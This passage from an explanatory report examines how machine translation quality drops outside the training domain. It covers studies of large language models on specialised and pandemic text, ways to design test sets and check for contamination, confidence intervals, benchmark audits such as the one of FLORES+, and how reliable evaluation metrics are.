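The experiment may also overstate results for languages that really have few resources. The researchers needed test sets, so they only simulated a shortage of resources. They built most of their dictionary by translating the 5,000 most frequent words in the English text, along with their inflected forms, with Google Translate. For a language with no good translation system, people would have to compile such a dictionary.

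### Large language models on specialised text

*Salute the Classic* (2024) uses Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, to repeat Koehn and Knowles's experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the same five kinds of German-English text. The copies did better than encoder-decoder models inside and outside their training domains. On legal text, for instance, the copy fine-tuned on legal text scored 62.0 BLEU, about three points more than its encoder-decoder counterpart.

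Fine-tuning on the Koran instead of law still lowered the score on legal text by as much as 40 points, to the low twenties. Koehn and Knowles's system trained on the Koran had scored 0.4 on law, although on a different test set. A larger version of Llama 2 did better overall but still had a wide gap.

Some of the errors were also milder. For a subtitle about examining a crime scene, the medical copy produced "the scene of the accident", which is wrong but close. The Koran copy produced "If you do not, you will not be able to help her", which omits the crime scene altogether. Llama 2's pretraining covers German and English well, so these errors come mostly from narrow fine-tuning. A user who prompts a general model without fine-tuning avoids this cause of error.

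Newer models do better without such fine-tuning. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared three large language models with the dedicated translation model NLLB on text translated from English. The news and fiction scores are averages for Bulgarian, Serbian, Swahili, Tamil and Zulu. The health scores cover nine other languages and come from a World Health Organization course on hand hygiene, so they can be compared with each other but not with the news or fiction scores. All scores are chrF++.

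| System | News | Fiction | News minus fiction | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (54 billion parameters) | 53.58 | 43.00 | 10.58 | 50.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.83 | 50.66 | 4.17 | 55.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.40 | 46.88 | 4.52 | 49.38 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 50.71 | 44.45 | 6.26 | 48.01 |

All three large language models had a smaller gap between news and fiction than NLLB. Someone who tested only on news would have ranked NLLB second, although it was the worst of the four on fiction. NLLB also had the largest gap when scored with MetricX, a neural model trained on human ratings.

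This is good evidence that the domain gap has narrowed, but wider training data may not be the only reason. Gemini received whole documents, while NLLB translates one sentence at a time. Merx and colleagues found that context helped the best models more with health text and fiction than with news. They write in their summary that large language models consistently outperform traditional ones, but only Gemini beat NLLB on health text.

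The health scores are unlikely to reflect contamination. The course materials were behind a login, and the researchers searched two large web collections and Google without finding any of the text.

### Pandemic text in 36 languages

The widest recent test covers many languages that the other studies leave out. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, translated 2,100 sentences in each direction between English and 36 languages. The sentences come from TICO-19, a test set from 2020 that includes encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news, announcements and medical conversations. Its creators divided the languages into three groups:

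- "pivot" languages, such as French and Swahili, which are widely used within a region or across the world
- "important" languages, such as Bengali and Tamil, which have many speakers in Asia
- "priority" languages, such as Dinka and Somali, which aid organisations particularly needed

The researchers tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five large language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Gemini and Claude models are light versions, and the researchers turned off reasoning in both GPT-5.4 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the results probably understate what large language models can now do.

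#### Which languages passed

Bansal and colleagues called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 BLEU and 45 chrF++, borderline if it reached only one of these thresholds, and unusable if it reached neither. The BLEU threshold is a common rule of thumb for understandable translations. The chrF++ threshold comes from earlier work on detecting toxic output. Applying both to the best system for each language in 2026 gives these counts:

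| Language group | Direction | Usable | Borderline | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot (9) | From English | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot (9) | Into English | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Important (8) | From English | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Important (8) | Into English | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority (19) | From English | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Priority (19) | Into English | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Pretraining may have mainly improved the English side, which would explain the difference between directions. The difference matters because health agencies usually need to translate advice from English into the local language. However, BLEU and chrF++ scores are not fully comparable across languages, so part of the difference may come from the metrics.

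Even the two usable results from English into priority languages are doubtful. Khmer is written without spaces between words, so the researchers scored it by single characters, which tends to inflate BLEU. For Lingala, Microsoft scored 44.17 BLEU, while no other system scored above 16. Microsoft may have had much better Lingala data, or its training data may have included some of the test translations, which have been public since 2020. The researchers did not investigate the cause of the gap.

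Four people checked the thresholds by rating translations into English from Hindi, Lingala, Eritrean Tigrinya and Dinka. They scored each output against the reference from 1 to 5, with 3 as the minimum for use in a crisis. Hindi averaged above 4.5 and Dinka 1.85. A rating of 3 corresponded to about 45.1 chrF++ but only 23.5 BLEU. With that lower BLEU threshold, translations into English from the four borderline priority languages would count as usable, and only those from Dinka would fall below it. But this estimate is based on only seven sets of translations, and the raters judged none from English into another language.

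An average score can also hide dangerous translations. Microsoft's Lingala-to-English system passed both thresholds, and the raters gave it an average score of 3.55, but they found critical errors in 7 percent of its sentences.

#### Dedicated services and large language models

Google Translate had the best scores for most languages. Bansal and colleagues conclude that large language models were not competitive with dedicated services on priority languages. This is mostly true for translation from English but not into English, where Gemini was usable for 13 priority languages and Google and Microsoft for 12 each. GPT-5.4 was usable for 10, GPT-4o for 7 and Claude for 6.

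OpenAI's content filters lowered the GPT scores. They blocked 18 percent of the Luganda sentences and about 27 percent of the Lingala ones, and the researchers scored the missing translations as blank. When the blocked sentences are left out, GPT-5.4's score from Luganda into English rises from 28.49 to 34.72 BLEU, and three more languages become usable. The lower score better reflects users' experience, because they receive nothing for a blocked sentence. It is unclear whether the filters misjudged good translations or reacted to hateful text the model had invented.

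Large language models can fail on particular kinds of text for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Vasileva and Sim (2026) found in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* that models declined to translate some vulgar, threatening or copyrighted text.

#### Changes since 2023

The researchers ran the same test on the two dedicated services in 2023, 2025 and 2026. More than half of the test set's languages had no commercial system when its creators compiled it in 2020. By 2025, at least one service covered every language tested. These chrF++ scores show that quality did not always improve.

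| Service and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Khmer to English | 53.70 | 58.69 | 60.67 |
| Microsoft, Dari to English | 57.44 | 57.45 | 63.11 |
| Microsoft, English to Pashto | 46.64 | 37.84 | 39.47 |
| Google, Somali to English | 57.53 | 37.13 | 59.39 |
| Google, English to Tamil | 54.18 | 56.13 | 53.11 |

Google's Somali score fell by 20 points and then recovered. An aid organisation that chose the service because of its 2023 score would have had a much worse system in 2025, probably without notice.

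#### High scores that may come from contamination

Some systems scored above 55 BLEU for languages with plenty of text, which made the researchers suspect contamination, so they compared scores across the kinds of text in the test set. From English into Spanish, Microsoft's system scored 53.9 on scientific text and 56.2 on news, but only 32.6 on medical conversations. The scientific and news text came from public websites, while the conversations came from a non-public collection.

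A domain gap could also explain the pattern. Conversations are very different from scientific prose, so a system might translate them worse even if it had trained on none of the test set. The announcements don't fit the contamination explanation well, since they came from a public website but scored only 41 to 44 into Spanish on every system. The scores are also uncertain because they are based on just 104 conversational sentences and 66 from news. If the gap is real, the overall Spanish score overstates quality for conversations between patients and doctors, whatever the cause.

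#### Prayers and invented health advice

At the other extreme, Bansal and colleagues found many hallucinations in translations from Dinka and Kanuri into English. For some systems, they say, all the medical conversations were hallucinated. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes:

- From Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o translated "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray."
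- From Dinka, Gemini translated a sentence about drive-in tests as one about people being tested who "were all remembered in prayer".

The models also invented content that was not religious. GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance into a statement about people having ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers, apparently because it recognised only the name "Panama". In the most dangerous example, Gemini translated Dinka text about protective clothing as a claim that the World Health Organization had not approved masks against COVID-19.

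Biblical-sounding wording also appeared in better translations. GPT-5.4-mini translated one Lingala sentence as "On the 19th day of the third month, three people survived", where the reference translation says that three people had recovered by March 19. The model also called doctors "healers".

These outputs resemble those of the older Bible-trained systems, and religious training text is a plausible cause. However, the researchers did not examine the training data, and the prayer mat suggests Muslim prayer rather than the Bible. They also did not report how often religious hallucinations occurred. All of the test text was about the pandemic, so the study shows poor quality on that subject but cannot establish a domain gap, because Dinka might score just as badly on scripture.

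Some models produced no translation for many sentences, a failure that is easy to notice. Claude responded to 62 percent of the Dinka sentences by stating that it could not translate them into English, and Gemini returned nothing for 79 percent of the sentences from English into Kanuri.

### Where the problem remains

For languages with large amounts of varied text, such as Spanish, French and Indonesian, domain mismatch is no longer the main worry with a current general-purpose system. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which professional annotators judged translations of four or five kinds of text in each language pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 language pairs, and the human translations for only 6 of 15.

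Translation quality still differed between domains. Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts, and fiction was the easiest. However, the organisers deliberately selected difficult documents for news, speech and social media but not for fiction, so this ranking partly reflects how they chose the texts. Separate tests showed that the best systems still had trouble with specialised terms. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami likewise cites studies from 2024 in which general-purpose models struggled with professional text.

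Invented content has become harder to notice in these languages. Vasileva and Sim give a Dutch translation in which the model changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" to North Korea's program. The addition fits the sentence, so a reader would have no reason to question it.

Irish has less text, and the kind of text being translated still makes a clear difference. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, found no invented Irish words in ChatGPT's translations of general news. On two science and technology articles and a technical talk, GPT-4 invented 21 nouns and verbs, and its smaller Mini version invented 52. A test on news alone would have missed this problem. One invented word was "tendeann", the English verb "tend" with a correct Irish ending. The researchers may have encouraged such inventions by instructing the model to translate every word except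 names and to try again if it left any in English.

The largest problems remain in languages with little text of any kind, including Dinka, Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde and Tigrinya, especially when translating from English. Meta has tried to reach many such languages with a system for more than 1,600 languages.

Reference books are not an adequate substitute for parallel text when a large language model translates. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) gave a model different combinations of a Kanuri grammar, a dictionary and sentence pairs, then tested it on general and health-related terms. The model did better with the grammar than with no materials, but the grammar without sentence pairs was not enough for specialised translation.

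## Designing test sets that reveal a domain gap

To find out how well a system translates health advice, an evaluator has to test it on health advice. A useful test also shows whether a low score comes from the system's training, from the text itself or from faults in the test. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. List what people will use the system for, in which direction they will translate, and roughly how large a share each use has.
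2. Choose or commission a test set for each use, and add one from the training domain for comparison.
3. Hold out whole books, documents or sources, so that no part of them is in the training data.
4. Search the training data for test sentences and near copies of them.
5. Translate every test set with the same version of the system and the same settings.
6. Put the same test sets through one or more control systems, and have people rate some human translations along with the output.
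7. Calculate a score and a confidence interval for each domain separately.

### Choosing and holding out the text

The best test text is a sample of what people will translate, such as a clinic's own leaflets. It should also have been originally written in the source language, because translated text has a style of its own, and using it as the source can distort the scores. Kocmi and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used only such texts. Bible tests nearly always break this rule, because both sides are translations from Hebrew or Greek.

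Evaluators also need to select documents the same way for every domain. The WMT organisers picked hard documents with a program that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, but they had too little fiction to select it this way. Sampling randomly from every domain keeps the selection consistent. If possible, the same translators should work on every domain, with the same instructions.

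The meaning of a test score depends on how the evaluator separates test text from training text. If the evaluator holds out random sentences, the score estimates quality on new sentences from documents already in the training data. Holding out whole documents gives an estimate for new documents from a familiar publisher, and holding out a whole source gives one for a publisher absent from the training data. Most users are translating text of this last kind. To test it with schoolbooks, the evaluator has to hold out every book in a series, since one volume often repeats the wording of another.

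Translation settings, such as the prompt, can affect scores as much as the text does. For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues translated 2,706 documents with several prompts and scored the output with MetricX, where lower scores are better. Asking the model to analyse the source before translating improved GPT-5.5's score from 4.74 to 4.45 but worsened Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 4.47 to 4.56. An evaluator who used different prompts for scripture and news could mistake an effect of the prompt for a domain gap.

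### Checking for overlap

Holding out documents does not remove sentences that also occur elsewhere, so the evaluator still has to search the training data. Suppose the test contains the invented sentence "Wash your hands with clean water before you eat." Three searches find different kinds of overlap:

| Training sentence | Exact match | Shared four-word sequences | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
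| Wash your hands with clean water before you eat. | Yes | 6 of 6 | Identical |
| Wash your hands with clean water before every meal. | No | 4 of 6 | High |
| Before eating, clean your hands with fresh water. | No | 0 of 6 | High |

An exact search works better if the program first removes differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. It should search the source and the reference separately, because some German references in the hieroglyphic test set also appeared in the training data, paired with quite different source text.

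To measure similarity, a neural model turns each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

An evaluator can use a sentence-embedding model to find the closest training sentence for each test sentence. The model gives each pair a similarity score, and a score near 1 means that it represents the two sentences as nearly the same. A person then reads the highest-scoring pairs to decide what score counts as too similar. Embedding models may be unreliable for a low-resource language, but the evaluator can run the search on the English side.

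A fair test should include some sentences that overlap with the training data. If every clinic leaflet tells readers to wash their hands, users will want that instruction translated too. The evaluator can keep the overlapping sentences but score them separately from the rest, which shows how much of the total score depends on them.

Nobody outside the company can search a commercial large language model's training data for test texts, so the best substitute is to test the model on text written after its training ended. For the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues collected news from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and a story published in April. WMT (2026) scheduled the release of the next year's test texts for 18 June 2026 and gave participants two weeks to translate them. Another approach, described in *PAMT* (2026), is to exclude languages covered in the later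 stages of the baseline models' training. That test used 59 of the more than 200 languages in the FLORES+ benchmark. Excluding languages this way reduces the risk of contamination, but the test sentences could still have been in the earlier, much larger pretraining data.

New text can also change the ranking of systems. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, compared their translation model with others on WMT24++, an older public test set, and on the 2026 test set. Google Translate scored 80.8 against their model's 80.6 on the old set, but 68.2 against 83.6 on the new one. They used a different automatic metric for each set, so this is not evidence of contamination. The 2026 texts also came with instructions about formality, glossaries and the like, which an ordinary translation service may not be able to follow. Such changes can make a test more or less suitable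 for a particular use even when the languages and domains stay the same.

### Ruling out other explanations

If a system trained on scripture scores lower on health advice than on scripture, the health text may just be harder to translate. The evaluator can test this with a second system trained on all the domains, like the one Müller and colleagues used. Health text should replace part of the scripture in the second system's training data, so that the amount of text doesn't affect the comparison. A project with only a few hundred health sentences can't run this control properly, because it needs them for the test.

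An independent baseline, such as a commercial service, is cheaper. Suppose, with invented scores, that a Bible-trained system gets 40 on scripture and 15 on health advice, while the baseline gets 30 and 28. The extra drop is

(40 − 15) − (30 − 28) = 23

If the baseline's score had also fallen by about 25 points, harder text or looser references would be the more likely explanation. A comparison with the baseline rules out fewer explanations than one with the all-domain system, because the baseline has its own strengths and weaknesses. Its training data may have included a lot of health text and little scripture, or the test set itself.

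Neither control shows whether the raters were stricter in one domain. For that, the evaluator can mix human translations in with the system's output, without telling the raters which is which. The human evaluation of the 2026 WMT task shows how useful such ratings are. People rated translations out of 100, including a set that Kanojia and colleagues had compiled by choosing the best output from seven models. On passages that a professional had also translated from scratch, the averages were:

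| Translation | Speech (267 passages) | Other text (1,096 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled from models | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| Human, from scratch | 83.4 | 83.8 |

The human translations scored almost the same in both columns, so the 11-point drop for the models cannot be explained by raters being stricter about speech in general. Part of the drop may come from the task, because the models worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors, while the raters compared the translations with the original videos. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Across all the rated speech, translations averaged 80.1 where the selection program had kept output from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and 52.5 where it had kept a smaller open model's.

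### Sample size and confidence intervals

A score from 500 sentences would have been somewhat different with another 500 from the same domain. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For BLEU, which is not an average of sentence scores, evaluators usually calculate it by bootstrapping:

1. Draw 500 sentences at random from the 500 in the test set, putting each back after drawing it, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
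2. Calculate the score on this new set.
3. Repeat the process at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the scores and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The range that remains is the interval.

For a domain gap, the program draws a new set from each domain every time and records the difference between the two scores. The example below uses invented adequacy ratings of 500 scripture sentences and 500 health sentences. For simple averages like these, bootstrapping gives nearly the same result as the formula

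margin = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of sentences)

so a reader can check the figures by hand.

| | Scripture | Health advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 72.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 20 | 25 | |
| Margin | ±1.8 | ±2.2 | ±2.8 |
| 95 percent interval | 70.2 to 73.8 | 61.8 to 66.2 | 5.2 to 10.8 |

The margin for the difference is the square root of 1.75² + 2.19², which is 2.8. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of sentences, though this doesn't show what causes it.

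Suppose an all-domain system averages 70 on the same 500 health sentences, 6 points more than the original system. Because both systems translated these sentences, each sample the program draws should use the same sentences for both. If the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 18, the interval for the 6-point difference is 4.4 to 7.6. Treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated would give 2.9 to 9.1 if each had a standard deviation of 25. The paired interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation that comes from some sentences being hard for every system.

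All of these intervals assume that the sentences are independent, which is seldom true. If one leaflet is about an unfamiliar disease, all of its sentences may be hard. Suppose that each set of 500 sentences comes from 25 documents of 20 sentences, and that ratings within a document have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then larger by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

and the interval for the 8-point gap widens to between 3.2 and 12.8. To allow for this, the program should draw whole documents instead of sentences. It can't do so in any useful way if there are hardly any documents. In the 2025 WMT competition, the English fiction consisted of 85 passages, but all of them came from two chapters of a single amateur story. A system's score on them is poor evidence about fiction by other writers, however narrow the interval.

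The evaluator must also decide whether each passage or each document counts equally. In the 2026 WMT ratings, the translations that Kanojia and colleagues compiled averaged 75.8 when every passage counted equally, ranking 13th of 44 systems, but 67.4 when every document did, ranking 20th. Speech was their weakest domain, and it made up 20 percent of the passages but 66 percent of the documents because each speech document was a single passage. Changing the unit therefore unintentionally changed the mixture of domains. Separate scores for each domain largely avoid this problem.

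### Comparing the available test sets

Few evaluators can commission all their test text, so most start with a public benchmark. The table compares six.

| Test set | Languages | Original language | Text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Over 200 | English | News, children's non-fiction, travel guides | Poor translations in some languages |
| BOUQuET | 275 | Several | Written for the test | Not a sample of real use |
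| NTREX-128 | 128 | English | News | Only one domain |
| IN22 | 22 | Mostly English | General | Little support for comparing domains |
| COILD | 21 | Hindi | Eight domains | English not included |
| WMT 2026 | 23 pairs | English, Czech, Chinese | Mostly speech and social media | Few human references |

FLORES+ is the best known of these benchmarks. According to the download page *FLORES-200* (2022), its 3,001 sentences come from 842 web articles, all from volunteer-written Wikimedia sites. Dale (2025) reports seven extensions or revisions of FLORES+ and related datasets in one year, and WMT invited more in 2026, so an evaluator should record which version they used.

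BOUQuET, a test set that Alastruey and colleagues describe, avoids depending on English because its creators wrote the text from scratch in several languages. New text also lowers the risk of contamination, though the risk will grow because the test set is public. BOUQuET covers only a fraction of the 1,600 languages in the researchers' project. To test translation from English on a much larger scale, they used Bible translations in 1,560 languages. For most of those languages, one of the newest and widest evaluations therefore covers only Bible text, the domain most likely to be in the training data.

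COILD is the most useful of the six for schoolbooks because it has 600 education sentences. It also has 200 each about governance, health, law, science and technology, tourism, climate and agriculture. Singh and colleagues took the text from sources originally written in Indian languages. One language expert translated each sentence and another checked it. The sentences are the same in every language, so an evaluator can test Bengali to Marathi as easily as Hindi to Bengali. COILD can't test translation from English, which a health agency might need most. It also has a training corpus from the same eight domains, so a system trained on that corpus would be tested on the same kinds of text it learned from.

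Singh and colleagues also criticize IN22 and NTREX-128, arguing that text originally written in English represents Indian subjects and styles poorly. They were promoting an alternative, but the origin of the text is easy to verify.

The WMT test set has the newest text and uses whole documents instead of single sentences, but its documents are spread very unevenly across domains. In 16 of the language pairs, Kanojia and colleagues count 2,090 documents from speech, 737 from social media, 259 from news and only 63 from education. Ten of these pairs have no human reference. For some others, the reference is machine output corrected by a person, which may favour systems that produce similar wording.

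None of the six tests scripture or children's stories, so anyone evaluating a system trained on either has to hold out in-domain test text from their own data. *Translation with Thought* (2026) provides a convenient model. Its German-English evaluation has separate sets of 2,000 sentences for law, medicine, software, subtitles and the Koran, all domains covered by the training data. Separate Chinese-English sets of 349 to 1,200 sentences cover domains outside the training data, such as online shopping and conversation.

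### How a well-known benchmark can mislead

The creators of FLORES+ reported a translation quality of at least 90 percent. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, one native speaker of each of four languages checked the first 50 sentences of the November 2024 version of the development set. Each speaker marked errors and rated them minor, major or critical, where critical meant that the sentence had lost its essential meaning.

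The original researchers had not published the exact formula behind their quality score, so the auditors made their own:

quality = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) ÷ (3 × 50)

Each term in the brackets is a number of sentences, and a sentence with a critical error contributes zero. A second formula, which is usually more lenient, subtracts a penalty for each error in proportion to the number of words.

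| Language | Correct sentences | Critical errors | Quality | Quality by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 of 50 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 of 50 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 of 50 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 of 50 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Jinghpaw, spoken in northern Myanmar, had by far the worst result. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because of the traffic. In the Jinghpaw version, the police tell people to organise the houses that blocked the way, and the mention of the protesters' rights is missing.

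Some of the difficulty came from the English text. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted terms for a "pit stop" or a "net point" in tennis, and no native word for spring, because the region does not have four seasons. The Japanese sentences used the polite style of speech throughout, although written news normally uses a neutral style.

The audit has its own weaknesses. It used only one speaker per language, so it couldn't measure how much two speakers would agree. Most of the errors in South Azerbaijani were in spelling, which varies among its writers. For Japanese, the results list 25 cases of untranslated text but only 16 incorrect sentences, so the auditors must have counted some sentences more than once or made a mistake. The Jinghpaw result is too extreme for these doubts to matter much, but it would be wrong to assume that the data for the other 200 languages is equally bad.

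The auditors also tested how much a system could gain from copying names. They extracted the names from each English sentence, added the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid the penalty for short output, and scored the result as a translation. These outputs averaged 0.29 BLEU. A gain of 0.29 points out of 100 can hardly distort a comparison, though the auditors consider it a flaw in the benchmark. The filler words also lower the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much names add to an ordinary translation's score.

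#### The Jinghpaw experiment

The researchers then fine-tuned NLLB on about 38,000 sentence pairs from Jinghpaw folk tales and other narratives, and on 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary. They tested on held-out narratives, FLORES+, and 222 sentences of dialogue from a language textbook. The table gives BLEU scores for the larger of their two models.

| Direction and model | Narratives | FLORES+ | Dialogue |
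|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, original NLLB | 2.29 | 13.95 | 16.66 |
| Into English, fine-tuned | 12.95 | 5.41 | 23.49 |
| From English, original NLLB | 4.15 | 10.97 | 16.95 |
| From English, fine-tuned | 12.30 | 3.74 | 22.75 |

A developer who had tested only on FLORES+ would have concluded that fine-tuning had ruined the model, and would have discarded the version that scored better on dialogue. FLORES+ also made the original model look much better at translating narratives than it was.

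The gain on narratives is partly due to the training and test sentences coming from the same collection. The dialogue is better evidence because it comes from a separate book. However, the same linguist compiled the narratives, the dictionary and the textbook, so the model may have learned some of that linguist's translation habits. With only 222 sentences, small differences between the fine-tuned models mean little.

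The drop on FLORES+ has at least two possible causes. Training on folk tales may have made the fine-tuned model worse at translating news and travel writing. The faulty Jinghpaw text may also have contributed, because a correct translation into Jinghpaw won't match a wrong reference, and a system translating into English can't recover what the Jinghpaw text left out. The experiment does not separate these causes, but scoring both models again on a corrected test set would help.

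*Languages Still Left Behind* ends by calling for benchmarks with fewer names, less technical vocabulary and less content centred on English-speaking countries. This makes sense for a general test across many cultures. But for an agency that translates news or medical advice, handling names and technical terms is much of the job, so a test without them would also overstate quality.

### What a few hundred sentences can show

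The obvious objection to all this is the cost, since a community with little text in its language seldom has the money for professional translators. But the gaps that matter most are often so wide that a small test will find them. With the standard deviations from the scripture and health example, and sentences from separate documents, the number of sentences has the following effect:

| Sentences per domain | Margin for the gap | Highest rate of dangerous errors if raters find none |
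|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.3 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | ±3.6 points | 1.0% |
| 500 | ±2.8 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | 0.3% |

A test of 300 sentences per domain can establish an 8-point gap in adequacy, and even 100 would easily reveal drops as large as those of the African and Cherokee systems on news. Real ratings have similar margins. On 295 passages of software text, Kanojia and colleagues found a difference of 0.3 points between their compiled translations and human ones, with an interval from −2.6 to 3.0.

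The last column gives the upper limit of a 95 percent interval for the rate of dangerous errors when raters have found none. If they find none in 300 translations of health advice, as many as one in a hundred of the system's translations of such text could still be dangerous. A few hundred sentences are also too few to score vaccination, nutrition and childbirth separately, or to reliably detect an improvement of one or two points.

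Evaluators can save money by leaving out reference translations. Bilingual speakers can rate the adequacy of a system's output directly against the source, which costs less than translating every sentence. But they have to repeat the ratings for each new system, so references are a better investment if a project expects to test many versions.

Machine-made references cost even less, and they work surprisingly well for some languages. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems against both kinds of reference where a human translation from scratch was available. The rankings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones. But before they added a language check, their selection program chose text in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian, for 54 of 198 Kazakh documents and 63 of 198 Belarusian ones. Machine-made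 references would probably work less well for the languages with the least text.

Machine-made references are especially risky for measuring domain gaps because their quality varies by domain. Human raters gave Kanojia and colleagues' machine-made references an average score of 86.8 on software text and 63.2 on speech. A perfect translation would match the speech references less often, so an evaluator could mistake faults in the references for a weakness in the system.

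Paying a translator does not guarantee good references either, as the Jinghpaw audit shows. If the budget covers either 500 unchecked sentences or 300 that a second translator has reviewed, the smaller set is usually better. Its margin of error is less than a point wider, and adding more sentences would not remove the error that wrong references introduce into the score.

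## Choosing metrics and detecting invented content

Even with a good test set, the wrong metric can hide a domain gap or suggest one that doesn't exist. BLEU scores differ between test sets even for a system trained on every domain, such as Müller and colleagues', so evaluators should compare systems on the same sentences. Two other problems are harder to avoid. An average can hide a minority of very bad translations, and trained metrics, like translation systems, have their own training domains.

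### What an average can hide

Suppose one system produces 1,000 translations, each rated 76 for adequacy, while another produces 950 translations rated 80 and 50 hallucinations rated 0. Both systems average 76, but only the second would give some readers of a health leaflet invented advice.

The same problem appears in real scores. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features that help Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, start translating instead of doing something else. They then strengthened one feature at a time. The table gives average COMET scores and hallucination rates on about 900 English sentences.

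| English into | Original: COMET | Original: hallucinations | Feature A: COMET | Feature A: hallucinations | Feature B: COMET | Feature B: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.62 | 19.15% | 77.98 | 10.42% | 77.83 | 10.22% |
| Japanese | 44.80 | 30.76% | 47.62 | 17.89% | 47.95 | 20.36% |
| Russian | 54.36 | 29.46% | 55.59 | 16.37% | 57.20 | 19.26% |
| Arabic | 40.52 | 42.48% | 42.02 | 29.47% | 42.38 | 32.76% |

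Strengthening feature A nearly halved hallucinations in Russian but raised the COMET score by only 1.2 points. In all four languages, a developer using COMET to choose between the two features would have picked the one with more hallucinations, although the difference in Chinese is negligible. Wu and colleagues defined hallucination broadly, to include empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language. Another language model judged the translations, so the rates are not comparable with those from human raters.

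### Trained metrics in an unfamiliar domain

COMET uses a language model pretrained on many languages to turn the source, the output and the reference into vectors. Its developers fine-tune it to predict human ratings from these vectors. Most of the ratings come from past WMT competitions, where the same domains, such as news, often recur. In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics competition described such metrics as "robust to different domains", but they tested them on much the same kinds of text that the metrics had been trained on.

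In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on biomedical abstracts. They took the output of 21 translation systems in 11 language pairs and commissioned new reference translations. Linguists with medical experience then marked the errors in each translation and their severity, producing about 25,000 ratings of single passages.

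The researchers measured how well each metric agreed with the human ratings using Kendall's tau. If we leave ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs of translations ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. At 0.3, the metric and the raters agree on 65 percent of the pairs. The table shows the average of the published values for each type of metric.

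| Type of metric | Examples | WMT text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares words or characters | BLEU, chrF, TER | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Pretrained model without human ratings | BERTScore, Prism | 0.184 | 0.245 |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on human ratings | COMET, UniTE, BLEURT | 0.286 | 0.220 |
| Prompted large language model | GEMBA | 0.251 | 0.166 |

The fine-tuned metrics led the word and character metrics by 0.14 on WMT text but by only 0.05 on biomedical text, where the pretrained metrics without human ratings did better on average. From WMT to biomedical text, one version of COMET fell from 0.328 to 0.249 and BLEURT fell from 0.214 to 0.100, while BLEU rose from 0.134 to 0.213.

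Tau also depends on the translations themselves, and 72 percent of the biomedical passages had no errors, compared with 45 percent of the WMT ones. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the word and character metrics, which they assumed a change of domain does not affect. This assumption is doubtful, because BLEU's tau rose on biomedical text, while the tau for TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The WMT test set also had only three language pairs.

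A second experiment is more convincing because it used the same biomedical test throughout. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised its tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. COMET can therefore score medical text more accurately if it is trained on ratings of such text. Further pretraining on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET, so COMET's weakness seems to come from its fine-tuning.

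A version of COMET was still the best single metric on the biomedical test, at 0.284, so these results don't make BLEU the better choice for medical text. The study covered only one new domain and only languages with plenty of data, and it tested how well metrics rank single passages, not whole systems.

### Later evidence on metrics

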